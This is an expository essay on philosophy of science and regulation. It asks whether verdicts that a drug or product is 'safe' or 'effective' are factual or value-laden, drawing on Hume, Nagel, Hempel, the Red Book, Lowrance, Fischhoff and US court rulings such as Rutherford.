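# Whether expert verdicts of "safe" and "effective" are purely empirical or contain value judgments

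## What a verdict of "safe" or "effective" is, and where a value judgment could enter

In this report, a verdict is an expert or official statement that something is, or is not, safe or effective. Regulators, doctors and engineers often give such verdicts. In the United States, a company may sell a new drug only after the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has found it safe and effective for the uses described in its labelling. Food agencies make similar findings about additives, and engineers make them about bridges and brakes.

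A verdict of "safe" or "effective" sounds like a report of measurements, such as the numbers of recoveries and deaths in a trial. Since the middle of the twentieth century, philosophers of science have argued over whether it is only that or also contains a judgment that some harm is bearable, some benefit is worth having, or some amount of evidence is enough. Several key terms in this debate come in pairs that people don't distinguish in ordinary speech.

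A verdict of "safe" or "effective" is a judgment that a thing meets a standard, which is the rule for what it must satisfy before anyone may call it safe or effective. A threshold is a number within that rule. In a driving test, the standard might be that a candidate must reach the pass mark on a written paper and then complete a drive without a serious fault. The pass mark is a threshold, and the examiner's "pass" is the verdict. Engineers commonly make bridges strong enough for two or three times the heaviest load they predict, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk*. That factor of two or three is a threshold within a standard of adequate strength.

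### Hazard, harm and risk

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission (ISO/IEC) wrote the guide *Safety aspects* (2014) for people who draft safety standards. Its definitions are meant for every kind of product. It defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment, and a hazard as a potential source of harm. For example, a wet floor is a hazard, and a broken wrist from slipping on it is a harm.

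People often confuse risk with hazard. The European Food Information Council's *Hazard vs. Risk* (2024) gives the example of cars, which are a hazard to anyone who crosses a road. The risk of an accident is high on a highway and low on a country road because the exposure differs. The European Food Safety Authority's *Hazard vs. Risk* defines risk as the likelihood that a hazard will cause harm. ISO/IEC's definition also includes the severity of the harm. Under the first definition, a one-in-a-hundred chance of a headache is as great a risk as the same chance of a stroke, but under the second, the stroke is a much greater risk.

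Specialists use "risk" in still other ways. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) illustrated five of them with smoking. The word can mean an unwanted event (lung cancer is a risk), the cause of such an event (smoking is a risk), or a probability (the risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life is as high as 50%). Risk analysts mostly use it to mean the probability of an event multiplied by a measure of how bad the event is. In decision theory, a choice is "under risk" when the probabilities are known.

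Multiplying the probability of a harm by its severity gives a convenient single figure, but that figure omits differences that can matter to a choice. A 1 in 1,000 chance that one person will die gives 0.001 expected deaths, while a 1 in 100,000 chance that fifty people will die gives 0.0005, so the first counts as twice the risk. Yet the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which discusses this pair, points out that a cautious person may prefer the first in order to avoid the larger disaster. For verdicts of safety, it is therefore better to define risk as the possible harms of a thing together with how likely and how severe they are, without combining these into one number.

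### Efficacy and effectiveness

Two terms for benefit, efficacy and effectiveness, are easily confused. Efficacy is how well a treatment works under the controlled conditions of a trial, and effectiveness is how well it works in ordinary use. *Tempering implementation optimism* (2025) expresses the distinction as two questions, "can it work?" and "does it work in practice?"

Calling a contraceptive "effective" assumes some conditions of use. *Are Dual-Method Messages Undermining STI/HIV Prevention?* (2011) put the pregnancy rate at 0.3% for women who use the pill perfectly and 8.7% for women who use it as people typically do, which includes forgetting some tablets. Typical use also varies with the setting. *Three-Year Contraceptive Failure Rates During the HER Salt Lake Contraceptive Initiative* (2026) describes an American cohort whose participants received several months' supplies free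 of charge. Users of pills, rings, injections and condoms together had a first-year failure rate of 1.6 per 100. The two studies differ in population and mix of methods, so the whole gap can't be attributed to free supplies.

The terms have changed meaning. Archie Cochrane wrote "effectiveness" for what is now called efficacy, and "efficiency" for what is now called effectiveness. The health researcher Brian Flay, who credited Cochrane with the distinction, fixed the modern usage in 1986. *The efficacy-effectiveness distinction in trials of alcohol brief intervention* gives this history and Flay's definitions. Both kinds of trial test whether a treatment "does more good than harm", efficacy trials under optimum conditions and effectiveness trials under real-world ones. The paper adds that when a trial in ordinary conditions finds no benefit and nobody has run an efficacy trial first, researchers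 cannot tell whether the treatment is useless or merely lost its benefit in everyday delivery.

American drug law uses the single word "effective" where researchers distinguish efficacy from effectiveness. The FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) explains that a company demonstrates effectiveness by "substantial evidence" that the drug will have the effect the company claims for it. Before approval, that evidence comes largely from controlled trials, so a newly approved drug that the law calls effective has usually shown efficacy.

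### Facts and values

A value judgment says that something is good, bad, important or worth its drawbacks. A factual statement describes what is the case. "One user in fifty wakes up dizzy" is factual, while "a night's sleep is worth a one-in-fifty risk of waking up dizzy" is a value judgment. Statements about what people value are also factual. A survey could establish that most users would accept the dizziness, but this would not settle whether they should.

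The classic source for the distinction is the third book of the *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740) by the Scottish philosopher David Hume. Hume noticed that writers on morals would reason in sentences joined by "is" and "is not", then switch without comment to "ought" and "ought not". He objected that "ought" expresses a new relation, and that a writer who introduces it should give a reason, because it seemed inconceivable to him that anyone could deduce it from statements of an entirely different kind. Suppose that a headache remedy destroys the liver in one patient in ten thousand. Nobody can deduce from this alone that doctors ought not to prescribe it. The deduction needs another premise, such as that relief from a headache is not worth that chance of liver failure, and this premise is a value judgment.

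Hume went further and argued that people do not discover vice in the objects they examine, but feel it as disapproval in themselves. His example was a sapling that springs up under its parent oak, outgrows it and kills it. The sapling stands in the same relation to the oak as a murderous child to its parent, yet nobody finds it guilty. One can accept the logical gap between "is" and "ought" without this theory of morals, and the dispute over verdicts mostly depends only on that gap. The philosopher Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, accepts the gap even though she wants scientists to use moral and social values in their reasoning. In her account no "ought" follows from an "is", but someone may have needed a value judgment to decide that a description was accurate enough to rely on.

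Some values are plainly part of science. A researcher fitting a curve to scattered data must choose between a simple curve that misses many of the points and a complicated one that passes close to nearly all of them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* lists simplicity and accuracy among the epistemic or "cognitive" values, together with scope, explanatory power and coherence with accepted theories. Philosophers usually consider these values harmless because they regard them as signs that a theory is true. Non-epistemic values are moral, personal, social, political and cultural ones, such as justice, pleasure or the conservation of nature. Not everyone accepts a clean line between the two groups. Helen Longino, for example, has argued that even a preference for simplicity can carry political values into science.

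The value-free ideal is the principle that non-epistemic values should play no part in deciding what the evidence shows. It applies only when scientists gather evidence and accept or reject hypotheses. Hardly anyone objects when moral or social concerns influence which disease scientists study first or how a finished result is used. The ideal describes what scientists should strive for. The claim that they could, at least in principle, do this work without any non-epistemic value judgment is a separate one, which philosophers call the value-neutrality thesis. A person may doubt the thesis and still think the ideal worth approaching. Much of the ideal's appeal comes from what happened when people flouted it. Nazi officials condemned the theory of relativity because its inventors were Jewish, and tobacco companies have sponsored research that leaned towards their interests.

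### From data to label

Suppose a company has developed a sleeping pill and wants a regulator to call it safe and effective. Before measuring anything, researchers have to choose which outcomes to count. They might measure benefit by how quickly people fall asleep, how long they sleep or how rested they feel in the morning, and harm by drowsiness, falls, dependence and deaths. They also have to decide whose outcomes matter, because a drowsy patient who drives to work endangers other people. The FDA considers risks to people other than the patient for certain drugs, including the risks of misuse and accidental exposure to controlled substances among people who were never prescribed them.

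Measurement also has limits. Researchers who study causes of death often take them from death certificates, which Douglas notes are sometimes wrong and are particularly unreliable for some rare cancers. Other effects are too small to detect. In an example from Hansson, a chemical gives five of the thousand people exposed to it a liver cancer that is otherwise very rare, so doctors can identify the victims. Another chemical also causes five cancers in a thousand people, but these are lung cancers, and they raise the number of cases from 100 to 105. Nobody can distinguish that increase from chance. Failing to find harm therefore doesn't establish that there is none, even before any question of values arises.

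The measurements have to meet some threshold. If the pill brings sleep nine minutes sooner on average, that figure alone is not enough to determine whether nine minutes counts as a benefit, or how many extra falls per thousand users would be too many. Regulators do not always set these thresholds in advance. The FDA says it weighs benefits against risks case by case, taking into account how serious the disease is, what other treatments exist and what can be done to manage the risks.

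Someone must also decide whether the evidence is sufficient. The FDA acknowledges that some uncertainty is inevitable at the time of approval, for example about how often rare and serious side effects occur or whether the benefit lasts over years of use. Hansson distinguishes two ways officials can act on data. Usually, scientists first examine the data critically and accept a claim as established knowledge, roughly what a textbook could state without reservation, and officials then act on that knowledge. But when data suggest a danger without proving it, officials may take protective measures based directly on the data, with less proof required. Hansson insists that scientists must judge the quality of the data in both cases.

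The last step is the label. An official verdict is usually more specific than "safe" or "effective" alone, because the FDA finds a drug safe and effective for a particular use in a particular population. It can restrict the sleeping pill to adults, require a prominent warning or ask for further studies after the pill is on sale. The verdict covers the intended patients as a group, so the agency may refuse a drug whose risks some of them would accept.

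Institutions divide these steps among different people, and their names for the steps can be misleading. EUFIC's *What are food safety risk assessments and why are they used?* explains that in European food safety, risk assessors such as EFSA evaluate how harmful a food or ingredient may be, while risk managers such as the European Commission and the European Parliament set the rules. ISO/IEC, by contrast, uses "risk assessment" for both estimating a risk and deciding whether it is tolerable.

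### Three places for a value judgment

One place a value judgment might enter is the meaning of "safe". A person who calls the sleeping pill safe may mean that its rate of harm is below some figure, or that the rate is acceptable. The official definitions lean towards acceptability. ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and they reject the popular idea that a safe product protects people from every hazard. A company shows the FDA that a drug is safe by showing that its benefits outweigh its risks.

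A value judgment could also enter when people choose what counts as a benefit or a harm, and how much of it is enough. Researchers face this choice when they select the outcomes, and somebody faces it again when setting the thresholds.

A value judgment could also enter in deciding how sure one must be. Hansson imagines a man who has checked a revolver carefully and says he knows it is empty. If somebody then points it at his head and asks whether to pull the trigger, he may reasonably say no because a mistake could now kill him, even though he has learned nothing new about the revolver.

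Some people regard verdicts of "safe" and "effective" as reports of fact. They hold that a measurable standard can fix what each word means, that any value judgment made in setting the standard comes before the verdict and is not part of it, and that scientists can judge the evidence by epistemic values alone. Others take "safe" to mean "of acceptable risk" and "effective" to mean "of a benefit worth having", so they find a value judgment in the words themselves and in deciding what to count and how much it counts. Proponents of the argument from inductive risk find a value judgment in the decision that the evidence is sufficient, even if the words are neutral. Inductive risk is the chance of being wrong when accepting or rejecting a claim on incomplete evidence. A more conciliatory position is that a verdict becomes a statement of fact once the expert says which standard it applies, though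 critics answer that "safe" may be a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "cruelty" does.

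## The view that the verdicts report facts

The case for treating verdicts of "safe" and "effective" as factual starts from a division of labour that the German sociologist Max Weber described early in the twentieth century. He held that science can find out whether a means will reach a given end, and what else it will cause, but cannot show that the end is worth having. A pharmacologist can tell a patient how much sleep and how many falls to expect from a sleeping pill, but the patient has to decide whether to take it. Stamenkovic (2024), in *Straightening the ‘value-laden turn’*, connects Weber with the traditional picture of how democracies use experts, in which politicians set the goals of a policy and decide how much each one counts, and scientists explain how to reach them.

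Weber didn't think researchers could work without values. As the American philosopher Ernest Nagel notes in *The Value-Oriented Bias of Social Inquiry* (1961), Weber believed that only a small part of reality interests anyone, and that people's values determine which part. He asked social scientists to understand the values of the people they studied without approving or disapproving of those values.

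Nagel argued that a statement about means can be neutral even though people care about means as well as ends. He gave the example of a man who needs a car and can borrow the money from either a bank or friends. The man hates to owe his friends favours, so he chooses the bank. His feelings about the two loans explain his choice, but they don't affect whether each loan would get him the car.

### Nagel on anaemia and Hempel on means

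Nagel thought that "value judgment" covered two different acts, and he used the example of anaemia, a shortage of red blood cells, to distinguish them. To decide whether an animal is anaemic, a physiologist needs some idea of a normal count, but that idea is vague because counts vary between individuals and with age and altitude. She therefore has to use judgment in comparing what she knows about the animal with a standard type. Nagel called this a characterising value judgment. If she adds that anaemia is undesirable, and is sorry that the animal has it, she makes an appraising value judgment.

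The physiologist can judge that the animal is anaemic without deploring its condition, though she can't consistently deplore the anaemia unless she judges that the animal has it. Nagel argued that this characterising judgment commits her to no values beyond scientific honesty. By the same reasoning, an engineer can use judgment in deciding whether a bridge is strong enough to meet a building code without making a moral judgment.

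Nagel accepted that "cruel" and many other words both describe and appraise. He pointed out that physicists use such words too, when they call a clock inaccurate, a pump inefficient or a platform unstable. "Ineffective" and "unsafe" look much like these words. Nagel granted that separating the description from the disapproval may be laborious, and that people easily overlook appraisals they share, but he saw no good reason to think the separation impossible in principle. Doubters therefore have to find a word for which it fails. Anaemia is an easy case for Nagel because physiologists can count red blood cells without first deciding what is good for the animal.

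The philosopher of science Carl Hempel drew a distinction related to Nagel's in his essay *Science and Human Values*. An instrumental value judgment is a claim that an action is good, or better than an alternative, for reaching a specified goal. A categorical value judgment is a claim that something is good without reference to any further goal. "Fluoride toothpaste is better than plain toothpaste if you want fewer cavities" is instrumental, and a trial can test it because it amounts to a prediction about cavities. "It is good to have healthy teeth" is categorical. Hempel held that science can establish instrumental judgments but not categorical ones.

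His distinction fits the word "effective" especially well. Calling a drug effective for insomnia seems to say that it is a good means to sleep, and one can agree with that while thinking the patient would do better to stay awake.

### The argument from a stated standard

These distinctions support an argument that verdicts are factual. Suppose a health ministry rules that a sleeping pill counts as safe if it causes no more than two extra falls a year per thousand users.

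1. Society, through a legislature or an agency, fixes the standard that a product must meet before anyone may call it safe or effective. Choosing the standard involves value judgments.
2. Whether a product meets the standard is a question that measurement can answer.
3. An expert who calls the product safe or effective is stating that it meets the standard.
4. The verdict is therefore a statement of fact, even though the choice of standard was not.

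Speed limits work this way. A parliament that sets a limit of 50 weighs lives against journey times, but once the limit exists, whether a car exceeded it is a question of fact. A driver who thinks the limit absurd and a campaigner who wants it lowered to 30 can agree that a car doing 60 broke it. If "safe" works like "over the limit", people with opposed values should be able to agree on the verdict and disagree only about the standard. The main attraction of this view is that it would let a regulator settle one part of a public dispute by measuring, without claiming to have settled the rest.

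Step 3 is the most open to dispute, because it is a claim about what experts mean by their words. In some regulatory work it is clearly true. The European Union's chemicals law lists criteria for substances that are persistent, bioaccumulative and toxic, meaning that they linger in the environment, build up in living things and do harm. Guidance from the European Chemicals Agency, which Stamenkovic quotes, allows an assessor only three conclusions: the substance meets the criteria, it does not, or the data do not settle the matter. Experts still use judgment in weighing the studies, but it is the kind that Nagel called characterising. These conclusions also avoid the word "safe", so nobody has to argue over whether they express approval. A verdict that does use the word needs step 3 as a separate premise, and anyone who thinks that "safe" means "of acceptable risk" will reject that premise.

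### Risk assessment and risk management

The best-known institutional form of the view comes from the United States. During the 1970s, federal agencies were drawn into disputes over whether to restrict substances such as saccharin, asbestos and formaldehyde. Critics suspected that policy was distorting the science, and Congress asked for a study of whether another body should do the agencies' scientific work. This led to the National Research Council's *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* (1983), later known as the Red Book.

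The committee defined risk assessment as the use of facts to describe how exposure to a hazard affects people's health. It has four steps:

- **Hazard identification** asks whether a substance causes a given harm at all.
- **Dose-response assessment** relates the size of the dose to the probability of the harm.
- **Exposure assessment** estimates how much of the substance people encounter.
- **Risk characterisation** combines these results into an estimate of the harm, with its uncertainties.

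Risk management means deciding what to do, given the assessment and economic, social and political concerns. The committee assigned to management the value judgments about "the acceptability of risk and the reasonableness of the costs of control."

The committee wanted agencies to keep assessment and management distinct in their thinking and documents. It did not want to move assessment to a separate organisation, as some in industry and Congress favoured. A separate organisation would respond more slowly to regulators' needs and would do nothing about the main problem, the shortage of data. The European split between EFSA and the Commission goes further than the committee wanted.

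The Red Book supports the factual view less than its reputation suggests, because the committee found policy choices within risk assessment too. When the data don't settle a question, an assessor has to choose among several scientifically plausible ways to proceed. For example, only some benign tumours turn malignant, so someone must decide whether to count benign tumours in rats as evidence that a chemical causes cancer. Counting them makes the chemical more likely to appear dangerous. The committee listed 25 such decision points in hazard identification and 13 in dose-response assessment.

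The choice of method can change a risk estimate a great deal. Researchers used three mathematical models to estimate what dose of one nitrosamine, a cancer-causing compound, would give cancer to one rat in a million. The models gave 0.03, 0.04 and 2.7 parts per billion. An agency that wanted to hold the risk at one in a million would set a limit 90 times stricter under the first model than under the third, from the same data. Methods of converting animal doses into human ones could change the calculated risk by a factor of up to 35.

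The committee called such choices "risk assessment policy" to distinguish them from the broader choices of risk management. It proposed that federal agencies agree in advance on uniform guidelines for making them, and that the guidelines allow departures when the evidence about a particular substance justified it. This in effect extends the argument from a stated standard, because an assessor who follows a written rule about which model to use can report the result as a fact about what the rule yields. However, the committee's line separates science and some policy about how to draw inferences from wider policy about what to do, rather than separating science from values.

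Later National Research Council committees kept the framework but relaxed the order of its steps. *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) still treated the Red Book as the model for current practice. *Understanding Risk* (1996) argued that officials and the people affected should help define the problem before the analysis begins and keep discussing it with the analysts. *Science and Decisions* (2009) asked risk managers to help plan an assessment so that it would compare the options open to them. It kept the conceptual distinction between assessment and management, and warned that managers' preferences must not shape the results. A defender of the factual view can accept these changes because they give values a larger role in choosing the questions, while the evidence still determines the answers.

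### Stamenkovic and the shared corpus

Stamenkovic, a philosopher at Uppsala University, wants to limit the influence of values more tightly than the Red Book committee did. He argues for minimising the influence of non-epistemic values in what he calls the core of inquiry, where scientists accept or reject a claim, though he does not say they can exclude these values altogether. He gives three reasons that he thinks critics of the value-free ideal have not adequately answered.

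One argument for this view is that science aims at truth, and moral or political values do not in themselves help anyone reach it. A false claim that gains acceptance also does lasting damage, because researchers build on accepted claims and seldom go back to check them. A toxicologist who accepts a weak finding for the sake of a good cause may make it harder for others to discover which substances are harmful.

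Another reason to keep values out is the autonomy of the people who use the results. Patients and parliaments cannot apply their own values to the facts if experts' values are already mixed in. Stamenkovic draws here on the legal scholar Wendy Wagner, who described in 1995 how American agencies exaggerated the role of science in their limits on toxic substances. They did so mainly because courts were less likely to overturn a decision that looked purely scientific. Outsiders then could not tell which parts of a decision were science and which were policy. Wagner's evidence is a strong argument for being open about values but a weaker one for keeping them out, since an agency that declared its value judgments would also avoid this deception.

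The remaining reason, that the public would trust value-free science more, seems plausible but has the least support. Stamenkovic reports mixed results from online experiments. One gave some evidence against a general influence of values on trust. Another found no clear effect, and trust rose in some cases when scientists acknowledged that they valued public health.

Stamenkovic turns to Hansson for a way to protect the core of inquiry. Hansson pictures scientific knowledge as a corpus, a shared body of statements that scientists currently treat as established. Engineers, doctors and regulators draw on it for purposes nobody could have listed in advance, so a statement should enter only on strong evidence. Values may raise the evidence required for entry but never lower it. If aircraft designers need more certainty about an alloy than metallurgists normally demand, the requirement rises for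 everyone.

Hansson accepts that officials can still take protective measures on less evidence. In 2013, for instance, the French food safety agency ANSES recommended banning the chemical bisphenol A from articles that touch food, although its toxicity remained uncertain. Officials may rely on values to decide how much suspicion justifies such a ban, but the claim that the chemical is toxic stays out of the corpus until the evidence is strong enough.

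This rule also addresses a difficulty in Hempel, who held that scientific knowledge, considered as a system of statements, presupposes no values, although accepting statements does. Stamenkovic finds this contradictory, because whatever influences acceptance also influences which statements the system contains. Hansson's model does not keep science completely free of values, but it guarantees that values will never lead scientists to accept a claim on weaker evidence than its discipline requires.

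Stamenkovic thinks that expert agencies already work largely in this spirit. The International Agency for Research on Cancer (IARC) sorts substances into four groups, from "carcinogenic to humans" to "not classifiable", by the strength of the evidence. He admits that the number of groups is somewhat arbitrary, and that applying the phrase "reasonable confidence" in IARC's rules requires a value judgment. But he argues that the values involved are scientific, such as avoiding error. ANSES likewise tells its experts to classify a suspected hormone disruptor the same way regardless of which regulations might apply to it. Such documents are good evidence of what agencies ask of their experts, but not of how far the experts comply.

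The corpus model protects scientific claims from value judgments better than it protects verdicts. "Two users in a thousand fall each year because of this pill" could belong in the corpus. But a regulator's announcement that the pill is safe is also a basis for action, and Stamenkovic allows values to set how much evidence that requires. He notes that even if IARC's or ANSES's categories depended on non-epistemic values, this would affect reports for decision-makers, not the corpus. Calling the verdict factual therefore still requires the argument from a stated standard, in which the ministry's rule connects the number of falls in the corpus with the word "safe".

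### What the view concedes and what it requires

Defenders of this view can accept that values guide research. Nagel compared an imagined social scientist, who studies what keeps a free market going because he prizes free markets, with a physiologist who studies what keeps body temperature constant. In both cases the scientist's interest explains the choice of subject but leaves open whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Stamenkovic adds that values properly govern how scientists treat the participants in their studies. Values also enter into policy, including the choice of the standard itself.

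The argument succeeds only if the standard is stated. If the ministry had never published its figure of two extra falls, each expert would have to supply one, and two experts who disagreed about the pill might not know whether they disagreed about the number of falls or about the standard. Nagel favoured asking researchers to declare their value assumptions, but he doubted that they could do so fully, because people are unaware of many of their assumptions. He put more trust in criticism from other scientists with different commitments.

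The standard also has to be complete, so that the expert makes no value judgment when applying it. Nagel himself described an incomplete rule. A laboratory feeds a new batch of medicine to a hundred guinea pigs and will regard the batch as safe if no more than "a few" become seriously ill. If three do, the rule leaves open whether three is a few, and how sure the laboratory must be that the illnesses were an accident. Nagel accepted that someone has to settle the matter by comparing the lives of patients with the cost of destroying a good batch, and that this comparison is an appraising judgment. A defender of the argument can reply that the comparison belongs in the standard, for example as a rule that the laboratory may release a toxic batch in no more than one decision in a hundred, but the standard then has to be extended each time someone notices another such gap.

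The remaining condition is that whoever sets the standard is entitled to do so. A verdict could be factual without meeting this condition. If a manufacturer wrote its own definition of a safe sleeping pill, its claim to have met that definition might be true. But the claim would give a patient no reason to take the pill, because the manufacturer would have decided for her how much risk of falling is acceptable in exchange for better sleep. The argument therefore relies on a legislature or agency with the authority to make that decision for patients.

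## The view that "safe" means "of acceptable risk"

William Lowrance, an American writer on science policy, defined "safe" in *Of Acceptable Risk* (1976): "A thing is safe if its risks are judged to be acceptable." If he was right, a value judgment is part of the meaning of "safe". The argument from a stated standard instead assumes that an expert who calls a pill safe means only that it meets a rule.

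Lowrance began by observing that nothing is free of risk. Aspirin can make the stomach bleed, and people drown in their baths. If "safe" meant "without risk", nothing would be safe. Yet people convey something useful when they call aspirin and baths safe, so the word must mean that the risk is low enough. A toxicologist can count how many aspirin users bleed, but she can't determine from that count whether relief from headaches justifies the risk of bleeding. That depends on how much people mind bleeding and how much they mind headaches.

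Lowrance concluded that any finding of safety involves both measuring risk and judging whether that risk is acceptable. He regarded the measuring as a scientific task and the judging as a matter of personal and social values. A scientist who announces that a product is safe has done both, even if she didn't notice that she was making a value judgment.

The Red Book committee later made a similar distinction when it assigned judgments about the acceptability of risk to risk management. Lowrance disagrees with the factual view mainly about whether the word "safe" describes the measured risk or the judgment that the risk is acceptable. In his view, a scientific panel should report that a sleeping pill causes two extra falls a year per thousand users, and let the public or its representatives decide whether the pill is safe.

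Lowrance argues convincingly that "safe" does not mean riskless, but his argument gives weaker support to his own definition. A defender of the factual view can agree that somebody has to decide how much risk is low enough, and add that "safe" then means "below the level they decided on", just as "legal" on a motorway means "below the speed limit". To answer this, defenders of Lowrance's definition need a reason to think that no fixed level of risk could serve the purposes for which people use the word "safe".

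### Accepting options rather than risks

In *Approaches to Acceptable Risk*, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues (Fischhoff, Lichtenstein et al. 1980) argued that, strictly speaking, nobody accepts a risk. People accept options, which come with benefits, costs and alternatives as well as risks. A woman who agrees to an operation with a 1% chance of death has decided that it is better than living with her illness or trying another treatment, not that a 1% chance of death is acceptable. She could refuse a nose job with the same chance of death without contradicting herself.

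Fischhoff (1994), in *Acceptable Risk*, developed the point with three driving choices that no single level of risk explains. A driver accepts some danger whenever he sets out. He may accept more to overtake a slow car, and on another night he may delay his trip home until well after the bars have closed, because waiting is little trouble.

Fischhoff understood why people want a single level of acceptable risk. Engineers would have a clear target, and the public could judge how well it was protected without studying the technology. A regulator could settle the value questions once, when setting the level, and its technical staff could then check compliance mechanically. But when the US Environmental Protection Agency looked for such a level, after a court ruling about the industrial chemical vinyl chloride, it found none that was acceptable in all cases. It reported this in 1988, having surveyed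 the health risks that Americans face and the standards that various institutions apply. It listed other things that might matter, including whether the harm is reversible, whether people take the risk voluntarily, what they gain from it and what the alternatives are.

Even a very strict limit on risk can leave out differences that matter. Suppose a rule allows a factory's emissions to cause at most a one-in-a-million chance of death for somebody who lives at its boundary for 70 years. Fischhoff compared two people whom such a rule treats alike. One is a middle-aged worker at the factory who chose to live by the gate because the housing is cheap and he hates commuting. The other is a child whose parents couldn't afford to move away when the factory opened.

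Fischhoff thought people might do best to stop using the phrase "acceptable level of risk". He proposed asking instead whether a technology is acceptable, meaning that its benefits outweigh its risks for every member of society. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis totals gains and losses across everyone, so it can approve a landfill that slightly benefits a whole region and makes its neighbours miserable. Fischhoff's test would reject that landfill unless the neighbours also benefited on balance, for instance through compensation. He did not intend the test to be applied literally, which would give a veto to anyone who lost on balance and block most large projects. If a technology failed the test, its proponents would have to offer the losers better terms or show why it deserved an exception.

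This means the factual view cannot rely on one risk limit for all technologies, but it could use a more complicated standard. A legislature could set one limit for sleeping pills and another for cancer drugs, and both could refer to benefits. It would still have to revise the limit for sleeping pills whenever someone invented a better pill, because the old pills would then be a worse choice than before, even though they caused no more falls.

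### A drug that prevents strokes and causes bleeds

Suppose that a drug prevents 20 strokes and causes 10 serious bleeds for every 1,000 patients who take it. A large trial could establish both numbers. Whether the drug does more good than harm also depends on how bad a bleed is compared with a stroke. Let *s* stand for the badness of a stroke and *b* for the badness of a bleed. The net good for 1,000 patients is then

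20*s* − 10*b*,

which is positive only if *b* is less than 2*s*. The drug does net good only if a bleed is less than twice as bad as a stroke.

Someone who thinks a bleed is as bad as a stroke will conclude that the drug does as much net good as preventing 10 strokes. Someone who thinks a bleed is three times as bad will conclude that it does as much net harm as causing 10 strokes. They can disagree in this way even if they agree about every number in the trial. In practice, most people would probably rate a typical stroke as worse than a typical bleed, so they would approve of the drug without argument. Their agreement makes the value judgment easy to overlook, as Nagel said of shared appraisals generally.

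In the table, the bleeds stay the same and the benefit shrinks, as might happen if doctors gave the drug to healthier people who were unlikely to have a stroke even without it.

| Strokes prevented per 1,000 patients | Serious bleeds caused per 1,000 patients | The drug does net good only if |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | a bleed is less than twice as bad as a stroke |
| 5 | 10 | a bleed is less than half as bad as a stroke |
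| 0 | 10 | a bleed is not bad at all |

Reasonable patients may disagree about the drug when it prevents only five strokes, but anyone who thinks bleeding is bad must reject it when it prevents none. If "safe" means "of acceptable risk", the drug has gone from safe to unsafe while causing the same number of bleeds.

A new competing drug can have a similar effect. It might prevent 18 strokes and cause 4 bleeds per 1,000 patients, in which case the original drug prevents two more strokes but causes six more bleeds. Anyone who thinks a bleed is more than a third as bad as a stroke should now prefer the new drug, and might well say that the old one's risk is no longer acceptable.

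A pharmacologist could object that the drug in the bottom row of the table is as safe as it was in the top row and has only become pointless. This natural usage suggests that safety and acceptability are different things. American law uses "safe" both in this sense and to mean "of acceptable risk."

### What American law means by "safe"

The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 required a company to give the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, but did not mention effectiveness. If the FDA had taken "safe" to mean "unlikely to do harm", it would have had to reject some of the most valuable drugs in medicine. An overdose of insulin can kill, for example, but many people with diabetes would die without it. *Protection or Overprotection in Drug Regulation?*, by the political scientist David Seidman, quotes 1964 testimony in which the FDA commissioner, George Larrick, explained the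 agency's solution. Larrick said that the dictionary definition of safety would have forced the agency to take insulin, nitroglycerin and sulfanilamide off the market. Congress obviously had not wanted that, so the FDA announced that it would consider whether a lifesaving drug worked when deciding whether it was safe.

A Senate committee described the same practice in 1962, when Congress was about to make effectiveness a separate requirement. By then, the FDA considered effectiveness when a drug was meant for a life-threatening disease, or was so toxic that only its usefulness could justify giving it. The committee wrote that the FDA considered safety "inseparable" from effectiveness in these cases. For milder drugs, the agency could apparently consider harm alone. Seidman adds that the FDA's attention to effectiveness was limited anyway, because before 1962 it could not require companies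 to provide evidence of it.

Seidman also reports that an FDA lawyer told him thalidomide would be on the market if it cured leukaemia. Thalidomide was a sedative that caused severe deformities in thousands of babies around 1960. The lawyer's point was that a cure for a deadly cancer might justify a risk that a sedative did not. The FDA later approved the drug, with strict precautions against pregnancy, for a painful complication of leprosy in 1998 and for multiple myeloma, a cancer of the bone marrow, in 2006. The drug was still as dangerous to a fetus, but the agency considered the new uses worth the remaining risk. Seidman observed in 1977 that the balance between a drug's risks and benefits depends on values that people can't easily state or quantify and may not share.

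The Supreme Court endorsed the FDA's use of "safe" in a case about Laetrile, a supposed cancer remedy. Terminally ill patients and their spouses had sued for access to it. The FDA commissioner found that nobody had done adequate, well-controlled studies of its safety or effectiveness. A federal appeals court nevertheless sided with the patients, reasoning that "safe" and "effective" had no reasonable application to people who would die of cancer regardless.

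The Supreme Court unanimously reversed this decision. In *United States v. Rutherford*, Justice Thurgood Marshall (1979) noted that few if any drugs are safe for everyone in all circumstances, and that the commissioner usually calls a drug safe if the benefit doctors can expect from it is worth the risk. He added that for the dying, as for anyone else, a drug is unsafe if no possible benefit offsets its potential to kill or injure. The drug in the bottom row of the table is unsafe by this definition.

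Marshall went further and argued that even a harmless drug can be dangerous if it doesn't work, because a patient may take it instead of a treatment that does. He cited medical testimony that doctors can often identify a terminal patient only in retrospect, since some people who seem beyond help respond to treatment. A patient who gave up chemotherapy for Laetrile might therefore lose a chance of living longer. The danger comes from giving up the alternative, which fits Fischhoff's claim that people choose among options. Marshall's argument also suggests that the pharmacologist was too quick to call a useless drug merely pointless.

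*Rutherford* is strong evidence that American drug law uses "safe" in something like Lowrance's sense. It is weaker evidence about the word's ordinary meaning, because the justices were interpreting one statute and deferring to the agency that administered it. They also left it to Congress to decide whether dying patients should have an exemption.

A year later the Court interpreted "safe" differently in *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), the benzene case. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the permitted level of benzene, which causes leukaemia, from 10 parts per million of workplace air to 1. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the leading opinion that "safe" does not mean "risk-free", since people drive cars and breathe city air, and few would call these activities unsafe. OSHA first had to show that a workplace posed a significant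 risk. Stevens wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of fatal cancer from a drink of chlorinated water would clearly not be significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling petrol vapour significant.

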